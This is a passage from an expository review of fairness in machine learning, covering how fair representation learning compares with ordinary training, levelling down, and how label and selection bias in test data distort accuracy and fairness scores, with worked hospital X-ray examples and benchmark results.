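For MEDFAIR, the broadest of the medical benchmarks that Jones and colleagues cite, Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models to compare 11 algorithms. Five of these, including the method of Kim and colleagues, try to remove the sensitive attribute from the features. No algorithm significantly outperformed ERM on overall AUC, on AUC for the worst-off group or on the gap between groups. This is weaker evidence than a finding that FRL does worse, because a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. The result was the same when Zong and colleagues trained on one collection and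 tested on another, a case that the futility result does not cover.

Later work has not reversed the pattern. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared about a dozen methods on seven image datasets, including LAFTR, an adversarial form of FRL. They took more care than most to make the comparison fair to ERM. They tuned its optimiser and learning rate, then chose the version that came closest to the best accuracy observed for each group.

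They then looked for "fairness without harm", meaning a smaller gap between groups with no group worse off than under ERM. Most of the specialised fairness methods did not reliably outperform the tuned baseline, but a combination of data augmentation techniques, which train the model on altered copies of its images, consistently narrowed the gaps without lowering performance. This fits the small-sample account, because augmentation helps a model learn more from the examples it has.

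The benchmark results are consistent with the limit on IID performance, as is Jones and colleagues' own random-split test, in which FRL matched ERM or did worse. But not all of the benchmarks tested FRL. Pfohl and colleagues constrained predictions, not features, and Zhang and colleagues used an adversary that received only the model's final score. The limit still applies to both studies because it applies to any constraint. It explains why these methods rarely outperform ERM, but not how much worse they do, which also depends on how hard they are to train.

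### Levelling down

Several of these methods narrowed the gap between groups by making the model worse for the group it had served better, and some made it worse for everyone. Suppose women's X-rays are harder to read, so that when the best possible software wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy patients of each sex, it catches 90 per cent of ill men but only 80 per cent of ill women. No software can catch more of the ill women without wrongly flagging more healthy women. If false alarms stay at 5 per cent, the software can satisfy equalised odds only by missing more ill men.

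Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, attribute levelling down to this combination of enforcing equality and maximising accuracy. They argue that it need not happen when model selection has failed or when models are not expressive enough to treat the groups differently. In both cases the original model may perform worse than is possible for one of the groups, so a constraint could help.

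*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus et al., 2022) measured the effect on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses, and the groups were people labelled male and people labelled not male. The table gives averages over 13 attributes, in per cent, for an adversary and for a penalty on the gap in true positive rates. Each has its own baseline because the two used different training set-ups.

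| Model | Accuracy, better group | Accuracy, worse group | True positive rate, higher group | True positive rate, lower group | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the adversary | 93.66 | 89.52 | 72.29 | 57.09 | 15.20 |
| Adversary | 93.15 | 88.08 | 59.59 | 40.72 | 18.87 |
| Baseline for the penalty | 94.46 | 90.14 | 73.88 | 61.34 | 12.54 |
| Penalty on the gap | 94.42 | 87.86 | 56.11 | 52.34 | 3.77 |

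The penalty cut the gap from 12.54 to 3.77 points, but the model also recognised fewer of the true cases in both groups, and accuracy fell more in the group where it was already lower. A paper that reported only the gap could present this result as a success. The adversary lowered accuracy in both groups and widened the gap.

Zietlow and colleagues explain these results by splitting each group's error into three parts: noise in the labels (N), systematic error of the model (B), and error that comes from having trained on one particular sample (V). For groups 1 and 2, the gap in error is

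gap = |(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|

A deep network can fit its training images almost perfectly, and image datasets usually keep only one label per image, so disagreement between labels cannot count as noise. N and B are then close to zero, and the gap on new images is roughly |V₁ − V₂|. A model that makes no mistakes on the training images already has equal error rates there, so a constraint on those images cannot reduce the gap except by making the model worse for everyone. A model that guesses at random, for example, treats the groups equally. This argument applies to measures that a perfect classifier satisfies, such as equalised odds, but not to demographic parity.

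If the gap exists because the model learned too little about one group, the remedy is more or better data for that group. Zietlow and colleagues generated synthetic faces for the worse-off group, which raised its accuracy slightly, from 90.14 to 90.36 per cent. But the gap in true positive rates grew from 12.54 to 14.28 points, so equal opportunity got worse.

Zong and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy for the worst-off group, a standard known as max-min fairness. They consider it suitable for diagnosis, where a better result for one patient takes nothing from another. For allocating a limited supply, such as intensive care beds, they think comparisons between groups matter more.

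### When accuracy on one task is not the goal

A college, for example, might want parity for its own sake and decide to admit applicants from two groups at equal rates, accepting that its predictions of their grades will be less accurate. The futility result doesn't count against this policy, and Jones and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings where performance matters. A random split is also a reasonable test of demographic parity for applicants like those in the records.

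Another objection is that researchers have been testing FRL on too few tasks. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) returns to the purpose that Zemel and colleagues gave FRL, which was to produce a shared representation that others can use for any task. A company could clean its data once and share the result with many teams, without having to audit every model they build. Accuracy on one known task is weak evidence that a representation can be used this way.

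Testing a representation on only one task can be badly misleading. Suppose a classifier uses a representation to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. If someone replaced the entire representation with the classifier's yes-or-no answer, accuracy and fairness on that task would stay the same, but the new representation would be almost useless for anything else.

Pouget and colleagues therefore built a benchmark called TransFair from two existing datasets. Each has one task for training the representation and four transfer tasks that the method does not see in training. Their criteria for a suitable dataset are:

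- It has enough records, and at least one transfer task largely unrelated to the training task.
- It has a recognised sensitive attribute, and an ordinary classifier's rates of positive predictions differ between groups by 0.05 to 0.5.
- The transfer tasks vary in how closely they match the training task.
- An ordinary classifier is right about 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and beats always guessing the commoner answer by more than five percentage points.

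One dataset has census records for 183,896 Californians. Its sensitive attribute is sex, and the training task is to predict whether income is above $50,000. The other has 218,415 health records. Its sensitive attribute is whether age is above or below 60, and the training task is to predict a measure of other illnesses. The transfer labels agree with the training label for as many as 86 per cent of people and as few as 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

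Five FRL methods did reasonably well on transfer tasks that resembled the training task, but much worse on those that did not. On some of the health tasks, classifiers trained on the supposedly fair features had larger gaps in positive prediction rates between age groups than classifiers trained on the original data. Such gaps would be impossible if the features were independent of age, so the features still contained information about age that had not been detected on the training task.

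When Pouget and colleagues trained one of the methods directly on each transfer label, it reached a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness, so the transfer tasks were not simply too hard. They also tried rewarding features from which a model can reconstruct the original record. For one method, this clearly improved results on the unrelated tasks but worsened them on the closely related ones.

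This is a better test of FRL as a way to share data, but on IID test data, FRL still cannot outperform the best unconstrained predictor trained on the original records for each transfer task. A company might accept some loss of accuracy to avoid auditing every model, and TransFair helps it judge how large that loss is.

The company may also need unbiased labels, depending on what it wants to know. It doesn't need correct labels to find out whether many future classifiers will give positive predictions at equal rates across groups. TransFair measures fairness only by comparing these rates. It measures accuracy against the recorded labels and does not check whether those labels are correct.

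A hospital that shares one representation across several tasks would need more unbiased labels to test whether that representation helps find patients whom its doctors overlooked. Suppose teams working on pneumonia, heart disease and broken ribs all use the same sex-blind representation of the hospital's X-rays. The archive's labels can be unbiased for broken ribs but biased for pneumonia, so correct labels for broken ribs would not show whether the representation helps find the missed pneumonia. The hospital would need correct labels for each condition that its doctors might have overlooked.

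## How a biased test set distorts the scores

Suppose a hospital's test set contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each sex are ill. The doctors diagnosed the men correctly but recorded 200 of the 500 ill women as healthy. The hospital is choosing between two models. Model F flags exactly the people who are ill, and model B flags exactly the people the doctors recorded as ill. The hospital can score the models only against its records. The last two columns show the scores it would get if it knew who was ill.

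| Score | F, recorded labels | B, recorded labels | F, true labels | B, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Equalised-odds gap | 29 points | 0 | 0 | 40 points |
| Parity gap | 0 | 20 points | 0 | 20 points |

The equalised-odds gap is the difference between the sexes in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger. Both models catch everyone with a recorded illness. But F also flags the 200 women whose disease the doctors missed, and these count as false alarms when the models are scored against the records. They make up 29 per cent of the 700 women recorded as healthy, while F has no false alarms among men. When the models are scored against the true labels, B catches every ill man but only 300 of the 500 ill women.

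The parity gap does not depend on the labels. F flags 500 men and 500 women, and B flags 500 men and 300 women, regardless of who was really ill. A hospital that chose by accuracy or by equalised odds would pick B.

B is an extreme case. If the doctors missed cases at random, nothing in the images would show which women they had missed, so no model could learn to copy their mistakes exactly. Testing against the records would then shrink the measured difference between a good model and a bad one. For example, one model might catch 90 per cent of ill women and another 60 per cent, while both wrongly flag 5 per cent of healthy women. Their true accuracy for women would be 92.5 and 77.5 per cent, but their accuracy measured against the records would be 76.5 and 73.5 per cent. The better model would also have the higher false positive rate on the records, at 29 per cent against 21.

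Random mistakes can still reverse the ranking of two models when the images are ambiguous. In the hospital's archive, the sex-blind model found more of the ill women than the ERM model did but scored lower on the records.

Missing records also distort the parity gap. Suppose the doctors labelled everyone correctly, but half of the ill women took their X-rays to another hospital. The test set now has 1,000 men and 750 women, of whom 250 are ill. Model F still makes no mistakes, but it flags 50 per cent of the men and 33 per cent of the women, so it seems to violate demographic parity by 17 points. To close this gap, a model that catches every ill woman would also have to flag 125 healthy women, a quarter of all the healthy women. That model would flag 625 of the original 1,000 women, compared with 500 of the 1,000 men.

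### Which measures survive which bias

Under their model of label and selection bias, Favier and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a model's parity gap is the same on records with and without label bias. This is because label bias changes neither the people in the dataset nor their features.

Selection bias changes who is in the dataset, which can create a parity gap even for a perfectly fair model that gives each person the true probability of being ill. If women and men are equally often ill, but ill women are less likely than healthy women to stay in the dataset, the model's average prediction for the remaining women is below the true rate for all women. If nothing similar happens to the men, the average prediction is lower for women than for men.

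The size of the false gap depends on how much the images reveal about illness. In the example, they show exactly who is ill, and the gap is 17 points. Suppose instead that half of the women have findings that mean disease in 80 per cent of cases, and the other half have findings that mean it in 20 per cent. If half of the ill women are then missing from the test set, the women's average prediction falls from 50 to 44 per cent, a gap of 6 points. If the images revealed nothing about illness, there would be no gap.

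This kind of selection should not distort equalised odds, although that conclusion is not in the paper. If ill women are dropped from the dataset at random, those who remain are still representative of all ill women, so a model detects the same share of them on average. This no longer holds if, for example, women with faint signs of disease are more likely to be dropped.

### The earlier simulation

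Wick, Panda and Tristan had already observed these effects in a simulation in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They criticized researchers for citing label bias as a reason to build fair models and then ignoring it when scoring those models. To avoid this, they generated artificial people with two labels each, an unbiased one that did not depend on the person's group and a biased one whose error rate they could set.

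They also used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants from a Florida county. They treated its record of who reoffended within two years as unbiased, added biased labels, and dropped some defendants so that both groups had the same rate of reoffending.

The comparison included an ordinary classifier and three fair ones, all trained on the biased labels. The first fair classifier used a penalty for any parity gap on its training data. The second used reweighing, which weights the training records so that label and group are independent. The third used the same penalty as the first, but computed it on separate records without labels.

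When Wick and colleagues scored the classifiers on the biased labels, the fairer ones sometimes did worse than the ordinary one. On the unbiased labels they did better, and their lead grew as the experimenters added label bias. (The score was F1, which combines how many positive cases a classifier finds with how many of its positive predictions are right.)

Wick and colleagues got a different result with selection bias, when they made positive cases from the disadvantaged group scarcer in the training data but not in the test data. The ordinary classifier was unfair to the disadvantaged group. Reweighing and the penalty on the training data overcompensated and were unfair to the other group, and accuracy suffered in both cases. Favier and colleagues explain the overcompensation with their theorem that a fair model has a parity gap on data with this bias. A method that removes the gap therefore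 overshoots, as the model that flagged 125 healthy women did.

The classifier that measured parity on unlabelled records stayed close to equal rates throughout, because those records had no selection bias. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer called the assumption that unlabelled records are unbiased a critical limitation. The hospital would find this assumption hard to meet, because it would need X-rays from a representative group of women, though not their diagnoses.

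Extreme label bias can raise a model's score on biased labels. In the simulation, the ordinary classifier's score on these labels fell as label bias grew, then began to rise. Favier and colleagues point out that when the bias is strong enough, the recorded label depends almost entirely on the group, which makes it easy to predict.

Favier and colleagues also ran a simulation, training on biased artificial data and testing on fair data. It included the original FRL method of Zemel and colleagues and adversarial debiasing, a closely related method in which an adversary tries to guess the group from the model's predictions. Adversarial debiasing performed best under label bias but did poorly under selection bias, where it treated one group much worse than the other. The method of Zemel and colleagues performed poorly under both. The simulation tests the promise of FRL directly, but the features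 in its data came from a simple formula.

### Student records with added bias

Legast and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment on real records. They chose four datasets in which male and female students had nearly equal success rates, and treated each as an accurate record of a fair world. Two are the original and balanced versions of the Portuguese student data. The other two come from a collection of online-course records and cover 7,040 students on a science and technology course, 82 per cent of them men, and 7,632 on a social science course, 12 per cent of them men. The task is to predict who passes.

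To add label bias, they lowered the scores of male students before converting them to "pass" or "fail":

biased score = score − intensity × half the range of scores + random noise

The middle term is zero for female students. If grades run from 0 to 20, an intensity of 0.3 lowers a male student's grade by 3 points. Without the noise, a male student with a 12 would drop to 9, below the pass mark of 10.

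They also added three kinds of selection bias:

- Random selection removes male students regardless of their results.
- Self-selection removes male students with low scores more often than those with high scores. Legast and colleagues compare this to women with modest qualifications who do not apply for jobs in male-dominated fields, while similarly qualified men do.
- Malicious selection removes male students who passed and female students who failed.

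For each kind of bias, they made ten versions of the data, each more biased than the last. On each version they trained a neural network, a decision tree and a random forest (many decision trees that vote), with and without eight bias-reduction methods. They then scored every model on the original test records and on a biased version of the same records. The main results are for random forests, which were the most accurate and stable.

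Besides accuracy, parity and equalised odds, they used two measures of fairness to individuals. Consistency measures whether similar people get the same prediction. The generalised entropy index measures how unevenly a model spreads correct and favourable predictions across people. The table shows how the biased test set changed each score.

| Measure | Label bias in the test set | Selection bias in the test set |
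|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Distorted | Distorted |
| Parity gap | Unchanged | Distorted |
| Equalised-odds gap | Distorted | Distorted, but less |
| Consistency | Unchanged | Distorted, but less |
| Generalised entropy index | Distorted, and always makes the model look fairer | Distorted |

Label bias caused the larger errors. The results for parity agree with the theory of Favier and colleagues, and the small distortion of equalised odds is roughly what that theory would predict. Malicious selection removes students at random among those of the same sex and result, so any change in their error rates may be noise from a smaller test set. Self-selection also depends on the grade, so it changes which failing men remain.

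These errors were large enough to reverse the ranking of methods. With label bias on the science course, the two methods that did best on the fair test data scored badly on the biased test data in both accuracy and fairness. Three others scored well on the biased data but lost a great deal of accuracy on the fair data. With selection bias, a parity gap near zero on the biased data indicated an unfair model. Legast and colleagues found no reliable way to infer the fair scores from the biased ones.

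### How the eight methods did

The next table gives Legast and colleagues' overall verdicts from testing on fair data. It omits random selection because it had little effect. "Restores" means results came close to those of a model trained on the fair data, and "backfires" means the method added substantial unfairness.

| Method | What it does | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
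| Reweighing | Weights the training records so that label and sex are independent | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Massaging | Changes borderline training labels until both sexes have equal rates | Helps | Backfires | Backfires |
| Unawareness | Deletes the column for sex | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | Randomly changes some predictions to equalise error rates | No help or harm | No help or harm | No help or harm |
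| Calibrated equalised odds | Gives some people their group's average prediction | No help or harm | Backfires | Backfires |
| Reject option, parity | Changes uncertain predictions to equalise rates of positive predictions | Restores | Backfires | Backfires |
| Reject option, equal opportunity | Changes uncertain predictions to equalise true positive rates | Varies | Varies | Backfires |
| Reject option, average odds | Changes uncertain predictions to reduce the average gap in error rates | Varies | Varies | No help or harm |

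The effect of massaging depends on the kind of bias. Under label bias, some of the men's "fail" labels are wrong, so changing them to "pass" may correct them. Under selection bias, every label is already right, so massaging makes some of them wrong.

None of the eight methods tested is an FRL method. Legast and colleagues left out every method that builds fairness into model training, because such methods can lead a model to pick the worst candidates from a minority when better ones are available. The closest method they tested is unawareness, which also tries to hide the sensitive attribute. It did well, but they attribute this to fair data in which sex and success were almost unrelated, and they expect it to do worse where other columns reveal more about sex. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence about test sets but little about FRL.

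Label bias in the training data seriously harmed models without any mitigation, while selection bias often did little harm when there were many records and informative features. When Legast and colleagues removed the most informative features from the online-course data, self-selection did harm the models. But a model trained on this reduced data with no men did at least as well overall as one trained on the fair data. The researchers take this as support for an earlier proposal to save scarce, high-quality records of a disadvantaged group for testing.

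### Whether the trade-off is an artefact

Legast and colleagues argue that the trade-off many researchers assume between fairness and accuracy comes from biased test data, since several methods improved both on the fair test data. Models B and F show how this can happen. Replacing B with F closes the parity gap and lowers accuracy on the records by 10 points, but raises accuracy on the true labels by 10 points.

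How new this is depends on what earlier researchers believed. A NeurIPS reviewer worried that Wick and colleagues were attacking a straw man, because many prominent papers already say that the trade-off concerns accuracy on biased data. After the authors replied, the reviewer conceded that researchers in the field might be more confused about label bias than first assumed.

The bigger limitation, which Legast and colleagues acknowledge, is that the argument assumes the fair world meets the chosen fairness criterion. When men and women actually pass at the same rate, a perfect model satisfies parity, so predictions closer to the truth can score better on both accuracy and parity. But if one sex is in fact ill more often, enforcing parity lowers accuracy however good the labels are.

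Wick and colleagues found the same thing when they used COMPAS without first equalising the groups. Fairness lowered accuracy on the unbiased labels when there was little label bias, and began to help only after they had added a lot.

This assumption is still needed despite a theoretical result by Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019). In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, they prove that for any biased data there are ideal distributions on which the best possible fairness and accuracy can be achieved together, but the true distribution may not be one of them. For example, a model might be both fair and accurate in an imagined world where men and women are equally often ill, but among a hospital's real patients the rates could differ. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) defines an ideal distribution as one without a trade-off, so fairness and accuracy are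 compatible there by definition.

Equalised odds can also reduce accuracy when every label is correct. For example, if women's X-rays are harder to read, a model can meet equalised odds by levelling down, which means becoming less accurate for men. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, adds that this loss is unavoidable only if accuracy for the worse-off group cannot rise. Researchers have sometimes improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data.

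Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, treat the trade-off as a property of the data and estimate the best one that any model could achieve. They start from soft labels, which give each person's probability of a positive label. The most accurate model flags everyone at or above 50 per cent. To reduce the parity gap at the lowest cost, a model raises the threshold for one group and lowers it for the other:

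threshold = 1/2 ± λ / (2 × the group's share of the population)

The number λ sets how strongly the model favours parity. With equal numbers of men and women and λ = 0.05, the thresholds are 55 per cent for men and 45 per cent for women. The women's threshold is just low enough to flag those in the hospital's archive whose findings have a recorded disease rate of 45 per cent.

Soft labels estimated from the archive would make it seem that flagging these women reduces accuracy. Measured against the records, flagging them raises the error rate from 45 to 55 per cent. But 60 per cent of them are ill, so the true error rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent. The curve that Sharma and colleagues estimate is a useful limit for judging a method on a given set of labels, but it cannot show whether those labels are right.

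A trade-off between fairness and accuracy measured on biased records is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off for the patients. It is also too strong to claim that fairness and accuracy always go together on unbiased data. Even in the experiments of Legast and colleagues, where the assumptions favoured this claim, several methods made the models both less fair and less accurate.

### When fairness seems to help

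Conversely, a fairness method can appear to improve accuracy because the ordinary model used for comparison was trained on the wrong mix of people. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, study data in which the labels are correct and each group is represented accurately, but the groups' shares differ between training and use.

Suppose women are 5 per cent of the training data and 50 per cent of the patients at a clinic. ERM fits mostly the men, because mistakes on women barely affect its average error. A penalty on the parity gap gives the women's predictions more influence, which may happen to make the model more accurate at the clinic. Giving women's records more weight in training increases their influence directly.

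Full correction would weight the women up to 50 per cent, but with 50 women and 950 men each woman would count as much as 19 men, and the model would depend heavily on those few records. Asiaee and Aryan therefore choose a share between the two:

women's weighted share = (1 − γ) × share in use + γ × share in training

A γ of 0.5 gives women a share of 27.5 per cent, so each woman counts about seven times as much as each man. In practice, γ is chosen by testing several values on held-back training data.

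Their demonstration uses Adult, a standard dataset of census records, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained on 1,000 records, only 5 per cent of which were from women, and tested on equal numbers of men and women. A model with a parity penalty scored 76.2 per cent and ERM scored 74.8, so the penalty seemed to add 1.4 points. But the reweighted model, trained without the penalty, scored 77.5 per cent, 1.3 points more than the model with it.

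These figures are hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper. When women made up only 1 per cent of 1,000 training records, which should be harder, ERM scored 82.3 per cent on a balanced test set. The paper does not explain the difference, so the 1.4-point gain is weak evidence. In a less extreme experiment, with women as 10 per cent of the training data, reweighting raised accuracy only from 82.8 to 83.1 per cent. Adding the parity penalty then lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, to 78.5 per cent.

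The warning still applies to any test of FRL at a new clinic. If FRL beats ERM there, it may be because the clinic has more women than the archive did, even if no doctor ever missed a diagnosis. Comparing FRL with a reweighted ERM model would help test this explanation, provided the researchers know the clinic's mix of patients and the groups themselves have not changed.

The mix of people in a test set can change fairness scores even when training stays the same. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tested large language models as classifiers on the Adult dataset, using both random test sets and samples of 512 people balanced by group and label. Fairness scores were better on the balanced samples in 77.8 per cent of comparisons.

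### What the hospital can measure without fair labels

Some useful measurements need no correct diagnoses. One is leakage, or how well a new classifier can guess patients' sex from the model's features.

Leakage can also be a symptom of label bias. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that outline objects in images. In one experiment, they shrank the labelled outlines in a chosen share of women's photographs and left the men's unchanged. They report that this kind of bias makes the group easier to recognise from a model's features, presumably because the model has to tell the groups apart to reproduce two styles of outline. But leakage can also occur without label bias, for example when a disease really is more common in men.

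*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) gives a reason to reduce leakage. In its simplified model of how people judge written applications, a model trained on a representation inherits more of the label bias when the representation reveals the applicant's group more clearly. The same analysis shows that a model can be biased even when trained on correct labels, so finding bias in a model does not prove that its labels were wrong.

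The parity gap is a second measurement that the hospital can trust, as long as the only problem with its records is wrong labels and no group of patients is missing. The hospital still has to decide what gap to expect. Zero is the right target only if men and women are equally often ill, which the hospital cannot confirm from records whose labels are in doubt.

For written applications, a researcher can also change only the name, from a man's to a woman's, and see whether the prediction changes. Favier and colleagues similarly suggest switching the sensitive attribute by hand and comparing the scores. In their invented hiring data, no one with only a bachelor's degree gets a positive label. Among people with a master's degree, 75 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women get one, and among those with a doctorate, all men and 67 per cent of women do.

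The women's rate is always two-thirds of the men's. This is consistent with label bias if equally qualified people deserve equal chances. Selection bias would instead produce a constant ratio between the women's odds and the men's. But more than one set of biases can explain the same records, so we can't infer the true rates from the pattern alone.

A model can also pass the name test and still discriminate, for example by using a gap in employment as a sign that the applicant is a woman. The test is harder to run with X-rays, because sex shows in the anatomy and no one can change it without changing other things in the image.

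None of these measurements shows whether a model is accurate. If the hospital in the opening example flagged patients by tossing a coin, the flags would reveal nothing about a patient's sex, the parity gap would be zero on average, and changing a name would have no effect, but the hospital would miss half of the patients who were ill.

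## Why the bias in real data is seldom known

If a hospital knew how often its doctors missed disease in women, it could account for those errors when evaluating its software. But it can't learn that rate from its own records, no matter how many it has.

### One archive, two explanations

Suppose the archive contains X-rays of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Half of each sex have marked signs of disease and half have slight signs. The doctors recorded disease in 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women.

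One explanation is that the same signs indicate disease equally often in both sexes, and the doctors missed cases in women. In that case, 80 per cent of patients with marked signs and 20 per cent of those with slight signs are ill, which makes 500 ill patients of each sex, but the doctors recorded 40 per cent of the ill women as healthy. The other explanation is that every label is right and the same signs indicate disease less often in women, perhaps because breast tissue casts shadows that look like disease.

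| Patients | Number | Recorded as ill | Truly ill, if doctors missed cases | Truly ill, if the labels are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, marked signs | 500 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Men, slight signs | 500 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Women, marked signs | 500 | 240 | 400 | 240 |
| Women, slight signs | 500 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

The hospital sees only the first three columns, and the joint distribution of features, sex and recorded label is the same under both explanations. Any statistical test uses only those columns, so it is equally likely to indicate bias whether or not there is any. A larger archive would only give more precise estimates of the same percentages.

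The 48 per cent recorded for women with marked signs could also come from a true rate of 60 per cent with a fifth of cases missed, or a true rate of 96 per cent with half of them missed.

Whether FRL helps depends on which explanation is correct. As in the opening example, ERM flags men with marked signs but not women with the same signs, while a sex-blind model flags both. The table gives each model's accuracy for women.

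| Labels used for scoring | ERM | Sex-blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 70% | 68% |
| True labels, if doctors missed cases | 50% | 80% |
| True labels, if the records are right | 70% | 68% |

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, describe the same limit and give examples that make both explanations plausible. Doctors underdiagnose coronary microvascular dysfunction, a heart condition believed to affect mainly women. But some tasks really are harder for one sex. In an earlier study they discuss, models trained only on women's chest X-rays were still less accurate for women than for men on some diseases, possibly because breast tissue obscures the chest.

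A small measurement from outside the archive could separate the two explanations. The doctors recorded 260 women with marked signs as healthy. If the doctors missed cases, 160 of these women are ill, and if the labels are right, none are. If 160 are ill, a specialist who re-examined ten of the 260 at random would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding no disease. This works only if the specialist wouldn't miss the same cases as the doctors.

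Assuming that men and women are ill equally often would also rule out the second explanation, but without evidence. It would imply that 200 women were missed, but not which signs they had.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

In the example, every patient at least has a label, but often an earlier decision determines who gets one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes this in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. Similarly, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital learns the result of a scan only if a doctor orders it.

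The bank's records show every bad loan it made, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. If the bank rejected reliable applicants from one group more often than from another, its records lack the outcomes needed to prove it.

Suppose 100 women have the same X-ray findings. Doctors send 40 of them for a scan, which finds disease in 30. Any number of the other 60 could be ill, so the true rate for the 100 women is between 30 and 90 per cent. If the hospital drops the unscanned women from its data, it will record a rate of 75 per cent, which is selection bias if the scanned women were more often ill than the rest. If it counts them as healthy instead, it will record 30 per cent, which is label bias if any of them were ill.

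The doctors may have chosen whom to scan based on things the archive lacks, such as how much pain a woman was in. Two women with identical records could then have quite different chances of being ill, so filling in the missing results from scanned women with similar records could introduce errors.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they asked whether machine learning could improve on judges' bail decisions, because the judges' decisions had produced the data. If an algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, the records don't show whether releasing that person would have been a mistake. Random assignment can recover some of the missing outcomes, but most archives come from ordinary decisions. D'Amour (2025) discusses new statistical methods for the problem in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans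 make the decisions*, and research on it continues.

Selective labels and label bias can also occur together. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) considers a university that sees grades only for the students it admits, and whose grades understate the potential of one group. The proposed method learns a fair representation from all applicants, including rejected ones, and gives every applicant some chance of admission so that it can keep learning.

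The method assumes that potential is equally distributed across groups. Rateike and colleagues treat this as self-evident for potential, but note that it may not hold for every label. They could check their policies against true potential only on artificial data. They say that with most real data, one can measure a policy's benefit only by the biased label.

### What is known about the standard datasets

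The Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets dominate research on fairness in tabular data. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) lists their known flaws, which include contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes.

The Adult dataset has nearly 50,000 records from a 1994 census database. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, almost all the women and almost all the Black people in the data fall below the income cutoff of $50,000. An ordinary logistic regression is right for about 85 per cent of people overall, 91 per cent of Black people and nearly 93 per cent of women, although models usually do worse for disadvantaged groups.

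The high figure for women is less impressive than it looks. In the version of Adult used in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia et al., 2025), 31 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women earn more than $50,000. A model that answered "no" for every woman would therefore be right 89 per cent of the time.

COMPAS records a new arrest as reoffending. People who use it usually care about new crimes, but an arrest depends on the police as well as on the defendant. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews what is known about the difference between arrests and crimes. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that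 unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests.

German Credit is a dataset of bank loans with coding mistakes serious enough that the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version in 2019. In the data used by Ceccon and colleagues, 73 per cent of people over 25 are labelled good credit risks, compared with 58 per cent of younger people. The label depends on repayment, so it exists only for people who got a loan, and these figures can't show whether the bank was too strict with young applicants.

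Researchers therefore know a good deal about what is wrong with these datasets. To test FRL on one, though, they would need to know how many labels are wrong in each group and how the errors vary with a person's other features. For COMPAS, the evidence indicates the likely direction of the bias for drug arrests, but not how many defendants of each race committed a crime and escaped arrest. The incomes in Adult may be roughly accurate, but if the complaint is that women were underpaid, the missing label is what each woman would have earned with fair pay, which no census collects.

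Better documentation only partly solves this problem. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) recommends that the makers of health datasets highlight labels at high risk of bias, such as those that depended on individual discretion or stand in for something else. With such a warning, a researcher would know to distrust the archive's diagnoses of women, but would still not know how many cases were missed.

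A wider choice of datasets does not solve the problem either. Simson and colleagues assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with between 118 and more than 3.2 million records each. Nearly 60 per cent of the datasets come from the United States. Combining the datasets with their sensitive attributes gives 136 test scenarios. On these, they compared plain logistic regression with seven fairness methods, including adversarial debiasing and the original FRL method of Zemel and colleagues.

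Both tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably between scenarios, and no method was consistently best. Often a method changed a score by 0.01 or less. Zemel and colleagues' method sometimes failed to produce a usable model. These results are a good reason to distrust a claim based on Adult alone. But each test used a split of a single dataset, so accuracy and equalised odds still depended on the recorded labels.

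### How much bias would change the conclusion

When the bias is unknown, Fogliato and colleagues ask how large it would have to be to overturn a finding. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which statisticians use to see how much a result depends on an assumption they can't check.

They call people who committed a new crime without being arrested "hidden recidivists", and write α for their share of a group. They then calculate the best and worst cases for every way these people could be distributed. The hospital can do the same with missed diagnoses. Its sex-blind model flags the women with marked signs, so it catches 240 of the 300 women recorded as ill and misses 60, a miss rate of 20 per cent. If another 200 women are ill (α = 0.2), the model may have flagged all of them or none:

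60 / (300 + 200) ≤ true miss rate ≤ (60 + 200) / (300 + 200)

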